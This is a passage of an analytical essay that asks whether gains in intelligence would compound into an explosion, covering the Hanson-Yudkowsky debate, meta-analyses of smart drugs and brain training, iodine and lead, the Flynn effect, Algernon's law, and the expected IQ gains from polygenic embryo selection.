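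In a brief argument for the thesis, Chalmers wrote that a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of more than 10 percent. Even among humans, he wrote, small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example was the British mathematician Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

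Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the example comes from a single moment, the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. Sceptics accept that returns can be high for a while, but doubt that they stay high through many rounds of improvement. The second is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design things. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines had any design ability.

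Both objections are good, and the second matters especially for human enhancement, because a treatment that raised everyone's IQ would not necessarily produce more people with Turing's particular gift.

Thorstad's case is weaker where it relies on compounding, because gains in ability compound too. He argues that even slowly diminishing research productivity would become a severe obstacle over many cycles of self-improvement. But for transistors, an eighteen-fold fall in productivity accompanied a 3-million-fold gain. We can learn little from the size of the fall until we know how much ability the research added.

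Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers improve. Computing power has grown exponentially, but computers' ratings in chess and Go, and their scores in tasks such as weather prediction, have risen only linearly. The chess evidence depends on the scale, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that chess's Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. IQ raises the same problem. If every 15 points doubled a person's research speed, a steady gain of 15 points per generation would make *I* grow exponentially. Nobody knows whether research speed rises with IQ in anything like this way.

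If growth truly reaches infinity in a finite time, measuring it on a different scale cannot make it ordinary growth, as long as neither scale has an upper limit. But some scales do have a limit, such as one that measures performance only on a particular set of tasks. A machine's average time between mistakes can become infinite because it stops making mistakes on those tasks, even though it may be unable to do anything else.

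### Flat or explosive?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about returns to intelligence in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that growth with unchanging brains was a poor guide to self-improvement, which he compared to an investment. A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $30 in three years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the payments grow exponentially. In his view, an AI that rewrites its own thinking would be the first mind to reinvest in this way.

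Yudkowsky expected a mind that could improve itself either to stall or to explode. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, can compile itself and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but a second pass gives no further gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, improved itself a little and then ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky thought steady progress between these extremes would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

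The model only partly supports this claim. Exactly exponential growth does require *b* to be exactly 1, but values close to 1 give almost the same growth for a long time. With a starting growth rate of 1 percent a year, ability multiplies over a century by 2.9 if *b* is 0.9, by 2.7 if it is 1, and by 2.6 if it is 1.1. When *b* is 0.9, ability becomes infinite, but only after a thousand years. Fixed delays also widen the range of cases that grow exponentially, because they make any explosion with equal proportional steps exponential.

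Hanson thought Yudkowsky had chosen a few factors that speed each other up and left out everything that slows them down. In the real economy, he wrote, dozens of factors affect one another and form many loops that reinforce themselves, yet growth is usually still exponential. An explosion would need a loop much stronger than all the opposing effects.

Yudkowsky accepted that returns must diminish eventually, but he thought this would happen only well past the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. He guessed that scientists waste so much effort on mistakes and distractions that the thinking part of research could go at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that people can notice a flaw without knowing how to fix it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This seems right for living brains. Psychologists have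 catalogued human errors in great detail, but hardly any of their findings suggest which neurons to change.

Yudkowsky himself did not expect an explosion from modest enhancement. In the debate he imagined a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, and thought they might cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen years to about seven. That would be the fastest sustained growth in history, but he saw it as a continuation of the old pattern because the basic structure of the brain would be almost unchanged.

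### What human evolution says about returns

Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence against the claim that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more effort than the last. He assumed that natural selection worked on the ancestors of humans with roughly constant power. If each step had needed ten times the effort, it should have taken ten times as long as the one before. But the step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only about 1.8 million.

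*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, evolution would have used each improvement in the brain's design to shrink the brain and save energy. Instead, the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better designs must therefore have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

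One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which would hide growing difficulty as extra researchers do in semiconductors. Yudkowsky agreed that it had probably become stronger, but thought this could hide only so much. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. If each mutation's benefit had become very small, most of these mutations would have disappeared by chance and the brain would have stopped improving.

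This is a strong reply to anyone who says that intelligence always needs exponentially more effort, but a much weaker argument for an explosion. A worker of constant speed who faces a difficulty exponent of *b* makes progress in proportion to time raised to the power 1/*b*. Linear progress therefore means that *b* is 1, and a self-improving mind on the same curve would grow exponentially without exploding. Only accelerating progress under constant selection would put *b* below 1. Yudkowsky described the evolutionary record as linear or moderately faster than linear, but he allowed that stronger selection might explain all the acceleration. If it does, the evolutionary record would put *b* very close to 1.

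He had two further replies. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead, so improvement should be easier for them at every level. The record also mostly shows the size of brains, and research ability may rise much faster than size. The first reply is more convincing for software than for brains, because engineers can read a program's code but neuroscientists still don't know how the brain stores what it learns. There is also a gap between what helps an animal have descendants and what helps a scientist improve minds. If early humans chose the cleverest partners, for example, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one.

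Hanson said he did not yet understand how brain sizes could show that mind design escapes diminishing returns. This reflected a disagreement with Yudkowsky about method. Hanson preferred concepts already tested on familiar cases, such as growth rates, and distrusted new theories about distant events. Yudkowsky thought growth rates were the wrong thing to extrapolate because they depend on who is doing the work. The difficulty exponent is a reasonable compromise because it separates how hard the problem is from how able the researchers are, and we can estimate it at least roughly from past research.

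### What nobody has measured

This arithmetic shows that Good was wrong to say that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, because *b* could be above 1. It is also wrong to say that growing difficulty makes an explosion impossible, since improvements got harder in the 202-year example and still led to one.

The rest depends on measurements, which are harder to make than they appear in the model. The exponent may change, for example from 0.5 while researchers are repairing common defects in the brain to 3 once they have to redesign it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole course of the process, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out. Even a rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth will reach infinity. A quantity that grows by 10 percent one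 month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is growing faster than exponentially, but if the pattern continues it is still finite at every date.

Nobody has even a first estimate of *b* for human brain enhancement. To get one, researchers would have to complete at least two rounds of improvement, compare the work each round took, and measure how much faster the people enhanced in the first round worked on the second.

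## Can drugs, training or better conditions make people much smarter?

The fastest way to begin would be to make the adults who already do the research smarter. A pill or a training course requires no surgery and no wait for a new generation to grow up, and a neuroscientist who helped develop one could use it the same week. Researchers have tested both on thousands of healthy people and found small gains at best. Protecting children's brains from harm, for example by adding iodine to salt, has raised intelligence much more, but there is no further gain once a deficiency has been corrected.

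### What smart drugs do in the laboratory

Healthy people who want to think better mostly use three prescription drugs: modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy adults who were not short of sleep took one of these drugs or a placebo. The table gives the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

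| Ability tested | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | D-amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating what is in memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
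| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | – |

Methylphenidate did best, with an effect of 0.43 on recall, which means that the average person on the drug would outscore about two-thirds of the people on placebo. D-amphetamine had no reliable effect on any outcome tested. Its two large figures come from two or three studies each, and the results vary so widely that the true effects could be zero.

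Modafinil has a small overall effect, which Roberts and colleagues showed statistically to be below 0.2. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) gives almost the same figure, 0.10, from 19 trials. The drug's one significant improvement, in memory updating, may be due to chance. A drug with no effect has about a one in three chance of showing a significant result on at least one of eight tests at the usual threshold.

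The true averages may be lower still. Another 22 published papers did not report the numbers that Roberts and colleagues needed, and many of those papers found no effect. Ilieva, Hook and Farah, in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also saw signs that positive results were more likely to be published, and concluded that the benefits of stimulants are probably modest. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Marraccini and colleagues, found that stimulants made people more accurate on tests of processing speed, by 0.28 standard deviations, but no better at planning or making decisions, the abilities that matter most in research. Few studies had measured either of those abilities, however.

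None of these figures converts directly into IQ, because each test measures something much narrower. If methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 were a gain in general ability, which is a generous assumption, it would equal about 3 IQ points for a few hours. Even if every 15 points doubled research speed, the drug would make researchers only about 15 percent faster.

A second pill would not add another 15 percent. Many pharmacologists think the effect of dopamine and noradrenaline, the brain chemicals these drugs raise, follows an inverted U, with thinking best at moderate levels and worse on either side. This would explain why stimulants do more for people with ADHD, whose levels are probably low without them.

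### More effort, worse thinking

Laboratory tests of attention and memory may be a poor guide to performance in research, which requires finding an approach to a problem as well as concentrating on it. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. Forty volunteers had to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. The obvious method, adding items in order of value for weight, often fails because a slightly worse item would have made better use of the remaining weight allowance. Each volunteer took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, on separate visits at least a week apart.

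The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But on the drugs they worked harder for knapsacks that were worth slightly less on average. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They made six or seven more moves per problem on methylphenidate and on d-amphetamine, while the increase on modafinil was too small to be reliable. On all three drugs, each move added less value. The first full knapsack they tried also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly.

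People whose moves were unusually productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the drugs to speed up neuroscience, since neuroscientists are presumably already good at solving hard problems. But the experiment was small, and it used one puzzle and single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Someone who regularly took a lower dose might do better.

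Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested the drug on a task closer to what students actually do. Seventy-five students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. The average grade was 6.6 out of 10 for those who took methylphenidate before studying, 7.0 for those who took it before the exam, and 6.4 for those who took only placebos. The differences were not statistically significant, and Sambeth and colleagues concluded that the drug doesn't help. But with about 25 students in each group, a comparison between two groups would miss a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations about seven times in ten. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain as large as the recall gain in the table.

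### Training and the problem of transfer

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so enlarging it through practice might also improve reasoning. In one common exercise, the *n*-back task, a person watches a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that practice of this kind raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

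Training improves performance on memory tasks. In *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024), Syed, Lum and colleagues combined six meta-analyses covering memory practice, exercise, mindfulness and video games. They estimated an average gain in working memory of about a third of a standard deviation, and no kind of training was clearly better than the others.

The gains shrink quickly as the test becomes less like the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones. They improved by 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, which psychologists call near transfer, and by less than 0.1 on tests of reading, arithmetic, and verbal and non-verbal ability. Psychologists call this last kind of gain far transfer,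 and it is the only kind that would make anyone a better scientist.

Even the last 0.1 may not be real. People who have trained for weeks expect to do better and may try harder on the retest, while a control group that did nothing has no such expectation. An active control group, which spends the same time on some other activity, removes most of this difference. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* (2019) combined 14 earlier meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants. *Cognitive training* (2023), by Gobet and Sala, reports that far transfer in that work ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the type of training, when all control groups were included. With only active control groups and a correction for unpublished failures, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist.

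The best evidence that working-memory training can improve reasoning comes from an experiment in Mainz, Germany. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 572 six- and seven-year-olds in 31 school classes. About half the classes replaced one ordinary lesson a day with working-memory exercises for 25 school days. Just after the training, these children did no better than the others on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. Six months later they were ahead by 0.24 standard deviations, equivalent to 3.6 IQ points, and the gap was the same after a year. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

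Berger and colleagues think the benefits of working memory training take time to appear, because children with better working memory learn more from each later lesson. Most training studies stop after a few months, too early to detect these benefits. This is a serious answer to the null results, including those in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of 2,375 children that found essentially no effect on intelligence or school achievement.

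One reason for caution is that most of the exercises involved shapes and positions, as Raven's matrices do, and the children's arithmetic did not improve. The effect on school choice is also suspiciously large for 25 lessons, at half the gap between children whose mothers had a university degree and children whose mothers did not. Other schools should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. If the result holds up, a few weeks of practice in early childhood can add perhaps three or four points, but the experiment doesn't show that a second course would add as much again.

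Electrical stimulation of the brain has given similarly modest results. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp, while another version uses a current that alternates at a chosen frequency. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) pooled 56 studies of alternating current and found a small benefit. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* (2024) estimates that a single session of direct current accounts for 2.5 to 4 percent of the variation in working-memory performance, which is no better than training. Stimulation also has the same problem of transfer as training, because doing better on a memory task for an hour is not evidence of reasoning better.

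### Iodine, lead and schooling

Much larger gains have come from removing things that stop a child's brain from developing normally. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which control brain growth before birth. American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. The estimate is indirect, since it relies on how the army sorted recruits during the Second World War, but it is several times larger than any gain from a smart drug.

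Lead does its damage mostly in early childhood. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) combined seven studies of 1,333 children and found that IQ was 3.9 points lower at a blood lead level of 10 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4. It fell another 1.9 points from 10 to 20, and another 1.1 from 20 to 30. The first few micrograms do the most harm, so a country cleaning up its lead gains more from each further reduction. This is the opposite of the low-hanging-fruit pattern, and in the growth model it corresponds to a low difficulty exponent. But it does not lead to an explosion, because the gains end when the lead is gone.

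Such gains can still matter for research. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points. If lead harmed the brightest children as much as everyone else, IQs above 145 would be about 1.7 times as common among people who grew up without it.

Schooling is harder to classify because it both adds something and removes a handicap. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by 1 to 5 points, depending on the method. The lowest estimates came from studies comparing people who had the same test scores before their schooling diverged. Studies of laws that made children stay at school longer gave about 2 points a year, and studies of children born just before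 or after the cut-off date for starting school gave about 5.

It is less clear whether schooling improves general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took more tests at around 70. The pattern of scores suggested that education had improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*. More schooling is also a slow way to improve researchers. Even if each extra year added 3 points and the gains never tapered off, a scientist would need five more years of education to gain 15 points.

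### The rise and fall of IQ scores

IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century, while all these changes were happening. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that test publishers kept having to make their tests harder to hold the average at 100. In 1984 he showed that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, and in 1987 he reported gains in 14 countries. Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points in thirty years. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) analysed data on almost four million people from 31 countries and found an average rise of nearly 3 points per decade since 1909. The rise was fastest for fluid intelligence and had slowed in recent decades.

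In some countries the rise in test scores has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of more than 730,000 Norwegian conscripts rose among men born up to 1975 and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers in the same family, so the cause must be a change in the environment rather than less intelligent parents having more children. Danish and Finnish conscripts' scores have also fallen since the late 1990s. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied almost 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, number series and matrix problems but rose for mentally rotating shapes, which is hard to explain as a simple loss of intelligence.

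Flynn doubted that people had become so much smarter. A gain of 20 points would make people with IQs above 150 about fifty times as common, and he saw no sign that the Netherlands was enjoying a golden age of discovery. He came to think that modern life had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, habits that earn high scores on IQ tests. A person in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks today is that both are mammals.

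The statistical evidence mostly supports him. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that scores tended to rise least on the tests most closely related to *g*. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that the tests did not measure quite the same thing in different generations, so part of the gain came from a change in how people approached the questions. But part of the gain was probably a real increase in intelligence. Better-fed, healthier children with less lead in their blood should be more intelligent, and the tests on which scores rose most, such as Raven's matrices, are fairly good measures of reasoning.

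In 1998 Hanson used this trend as an example of improvement that never accelerated. Later data support him on that point, and the steady rise he described had already ended in Norway, where men born after 1975 were reaching conscription age from about 1993. Running out of easy improvements would explain why scores levelled off, but not why they would fall. If scores fall, people must have lost something they once had, or their habits must have moved away from those that help on the tests.

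The Flynn effect's implications for feedback depend on which abilities improved. If people mainly got used to abstract puzzles, researchers were not much more able than their grandparents, so there was no reason to expect progress to speed up, and the effect is nearly irrelevant to the debate about an explosion. If general ability rose, the effect is better evidence for Hanson than he realised, because people became much smarter over the same decades in which Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling. The first interpretation seems closer to the truth, so the trend deserves less weight than either side might give it.

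### Algernon's law

There is an evolutionary reason to expect simple boosts to be weak. Yudkowsky named this argument Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgeons greatly raise the intelligence of a mouse and then of a man, and both lose it again. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's version, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), is that a change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't is probably neutral or harmful to reproduction. If intelligence helped our ancestors reproduce, any change that would raise it must either have some other disadvantage or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

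The argument applies well to stimulants. Methylphenidate works mainly by slowing the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons, and a mutation could easily do the same. If more dopamine made people better at everything and had no drawbacks, the mutation would probably have spread long ago. So we should expect such drugs to help people who have unusually low dopamine or have missed a night's sleep, but to involve some trade-off for everyone else. The trials fit this expectation fairly well.

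Trade-offs have also appeared in experiments on electrical stimulation. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 study by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, in which stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating another part had the reverse effect.

The law is a rule of thumb, and it depends on the assumption that greater intelligence was an advantage. Benson-Tilsen allows that evolution may have begun to select against intelligence beyond some point. The law also doesn't specify how large the drawback of a change would be. A change that slightly increased the risk of starvation would not have been worth it for a hunter-gatherer, but an office worker might not notice it.

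The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this thought into a method in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They suggest asking why people have not already evolved to have any proposed enhancement. If there is no good answer, the enhancement will probably fail or have hidden drawbacks. They describe three kinds of good answer.

Conditions may have changed since human brains evolved. A brain that burned 10 percent more energy would have raised a person's food needs by 2 percent. That could be fatal in a famine, but today it is about the energy in half a banana a day. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but caesarean sections have made that limit much less strict.

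People may also want something different from what evolution favours. Contraception is the clearest example, since millions of people are glad to have it even though it prevents reproduction. Someone who could concentrate on a mathematical problem for ten hours without noticing anything else could be an excellent mathematician, but would once have been easy prey for a leopard and might well have fewer children even now.

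Finally, evolution cannot produce some designs. No series of mutations could give an animal metal wires, which carry signals far faster than nerve fibres. Evolution can also get stuck, because every intermediate step has to work. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix, which people might be better off without. A slightly smaller appendix may be more likely to become blocked and inflamed, so natural selection keeps it from shrinking. Benson-Tilsen adds that people could select for intelligence more strongly than nature did, which is the idea behind the genetic methods.

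These exceptions suggest where to look for improvements, but they do not show that any exist. For example, people have plenty of spare food, but nobody knows of a drug that would turn it into better reasoning. Most of the drugs people have tried only adjust the levels of chemicals the brain already makes, which is a kind of change evolution could have made.

### Two reasons for running out of easy gains

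According to Algernon's law, natural selection made the easy improvements before people began trying, so even the first improvement that people attempt will be hard. The law is easy to confuse with Hanson's objection, since both are claims that the easy improvements are gone, but Hanson was writing about improvements that people have yet to make.

The two arguments also affect different parts of the growth model. If evolution has already made the easy changes, the starting growth rate *k* is low, and people may need decades to achieve one substantial gain. But that is little evidence about the difficulty exponent *b*. Suppose engineers learned to add useful artificial connections between distant parts of the brain. The first thousand might take fifty years of research, because there is no example in nature to copy, and the next thousand only five. Or the first thousand might go where they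 help most, and the rest might add very little, as Hanson would expect. The weak results from smart drugs are good evidence that *k* is low for pharmacology, but they are almost no evidence about *b*, because nobody has yet completed even one large round of improvement with a drug.

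## How much intelligence can parents gain by choosing among embryos?

Algernon's law is a weaker objection to choosing among embryos than to drugs, because embryo selection relies on genetic differences that already exist between healthy people. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs from the same couple, and each embryo inherits a different mixture of the parents' genes. If parents could tell which mixture most favoured intelligence, they could have a somewhat smarter child without anyone having to understand how the brain works. The companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight already sell predictions of embryos' intelligence. Choosing with the best current predictions should add about 7 IQ points on average when a couple has ten embryos, but most couples have fewer and would gain less.

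### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. To find them, geneticists take hundreds of thousands of people who have completed a cognitive test and read their DNA at millions of positions where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position, they estimate how much higher or lower people score on the test, on average, for each copy of a given letter. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person. If a letter's estimated effect is 0.02 IQ points, one copy adds 0.02 to the polygenic score and two add 0.04. For an embryo, a laboratory removes a few cells, reads their DNA and calculates the score in the same way.

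Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that intelligence has no major genetic markers like those for Huntington's disease, only hundreds of places in the genome with very slight associations. This is true, but it doesn't mean that selection must fail, because small effects add up. In an exam with a thousand questions, no single question matters much, yet the totals still separate the students. Small effects do make a genetic score hard to estimate, which is why the first useful scores needed large samples.

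### Why scores are less accurate between siblings

Parents choose among embryos that would be full siblings, and siblings differ less than strangers do. The genetic variance within a family is half the variance in the population, according to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The other half comes from differences between couples, which parents cannot use when choosing among their own embryos.

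Scores can also reflect things other than the effects of the child's own genes. Suppose a variant does nothing to the brain but is common among families who can afford good schools. Children who carry it will do better on tests, so it will be included in the score. It will help predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. Parents' genes can have a similar effect by influencing how they bring up all their children. Embryo selection therefore depends on within-family accuracy, which researchers measure by checking how well the score predicts differences between siblings.

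A genetic score can lose much of its predictive power when it is used to compare siblings. The historian Emily Merchant notes in a UC Davis article that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. A score trained on education probably loses more than one trained on cognitive tests, because how long people stay in school depends heavily on their parents' money and expectations.

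### Calculating the expected gain

Three numbers determine how much a couple should expect to gain over picking an embryo at random:

gain = *M* × √*V* × *S*

*S* is the spread (standard deviation) of IQ among siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, half of the population variance of 225 lies within families, so *S* is the square root of 112.5, or about 10.6 points.

*V* is the share of that sibling variance the score can predict, which the companies' figures imply is around 19 percent. The square root of 0.19 is 0.436, so the embryos' predicted IQs have a spread of 0.436 × 10.6, or about 4.6 points. Their actual IQs would vary more than twice as much, because the score doesn't capture everything that affects IQ.

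*M* is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54, so choosing the highest of ten embryos gives a gain of 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7.1 points, over an average embryo from the same couple.

In September 2026 Nucleus projected almost exactly this gain, 7.2 points, but it advertised a number twice as large. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, points out that this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the lowest embryo should be as far below the average as the highest is above it, which makes the gap twice the gain over an average embryo. The larger figure applies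 only to parents who would otherwise have chosen the lowest-scoring embryo. Komando also mentions an outside analysis that put the gain over an average embryo closer to 5 points. With ten embryos, that would mean the score explains about 9 percent of the variance among siblings.

InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports a different objection from the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who said that one of Nucleus's figures, a shift of 10.8 points, depends on assuming that people choose their partners without regard to cognitive traits. But clever people tend to have children with each other, which increases the differences between families and leaves a smaller share of the genetic variance among siblings. If partners' IQs correlate at 0.4 and heritability is 0.6, that share is about 38 percent under standard theory, instead of half.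 A gain calculated from population figures would then be about 15 percent too high. A company can avoid the problem by measuring the score and its accuracy in siblings.

### More embryos, smaller steps

The table shows how the gain grows with the number of embryos. The last column assumes a heritability of 0.6 and a perfect score, one that captures every genetic difference between siblings.

| Embryos | *M* | Gain with current scores | Gain with a perfect score |
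|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 17.8 | 31.6 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten adds 4.5 IQ points. The next 900 embryos add 3.4, and the 9,000 after that add 2.8. To double the gain from ten embryos, a couple would need nearly 600.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, gives an intuitive explanation of why each extra embryo adds less. After ten samples, the next has about a one in ten chance of being the best so far. After a thousand, the chance is about one in a thousand, and even a new record will beat the old one by very little.

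This is a very clear case of Hanson's diminishing returns. In the growth model, the work needed for the next gain rose as some power of ability, but here the number of embryos needed rises faster than any power of the gain. Producing thousands of embryos from stem cells would therefore help less than it sounds. The formula covers only one round of selection, but children born from selected embryos can later select among their own embryos, which will have new mixtures of genes.

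Better scores also bring diminishing returns, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained, *V*. Doubling *V* raises the gain by only 41 percent. With ten embryos, even a perfect score would raise the gain only from 7.1 points to 12.6, so geneticists can't improve this method indefinitely by collecting more data.

### What people expected ten years ago

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman made the best-known early estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a future genetic score that captured all the additive genetic effects on IQ, which they took to explain half its variance. Predicted IQ would then have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. Choosing the best of two embryos would gain 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3. Shulman and Bostrom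 presented these as maximum gains, and the scores available at the time would have produced far smaller ones.

Branwen extended their work with the data available in 2016. The common genetic variants measurable at the time explained about a third of the variance in test scores, which limited the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 IQ points. The best existing polygenic score would have given about 3. When he accounted for losses during IVF, using data from two groups of patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

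The gain from choosing among ten embryos has risen from about 3 points to about 7 in a decade, so the variance that scores explain must have grown more than fivefold. This progress came mainly from larger samples and better statistics. The gain is now close to the limit of about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, that Branwen thought ordinary embryo selection would never exceed.

### The evidence from siblings

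The most detailed public test of a commercial score is *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, published in April 2026 by researchers linked to Herasight. They built a score mainly from the UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers, about 182,000 of whom had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. They left out sibling pairs so they could test the score on people whose data hadn't been used to build it.

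The main sample was 4,642 pairs of British siblings. When the researchers treated them as unrelated individuals, a genetic score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.406 standard deviations higher, so the score explained 16.4 percent of the variance. When they compared siblings with each other, the figure fell only to 0.355, so about 88 percent of the effect remained, a much smaller loss than for education scores. A second sample of 736 pairs of American siblings and twins, aged nine or ten, gave 0.363.

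In the formula, 0.355 replaces √*V*, so the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 0.355 × 10.6, or 5.8 points. The researchers argue that this estimate is too low. The British test had only 13 questions, and the results of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.61. Much of the variation in results was therefore luck, which no genetic score could predict. After correcting for this, they estimated the genetic score's correlation with underlying general ability at 0.456, which gives 7.4 points.

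The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not the luck of one short test. But it raises the estimated gain by more than a quarter, and it depends on an accurate figure for the test's reliability. If the true figure were 0.8, the gain would be 6.5 points. The American children took ten tests, which together were much more reliable, and their corrected result of 0.408 implies a gain of 6.7 points. That is probably the safer estimate, although it comes from a small sample.

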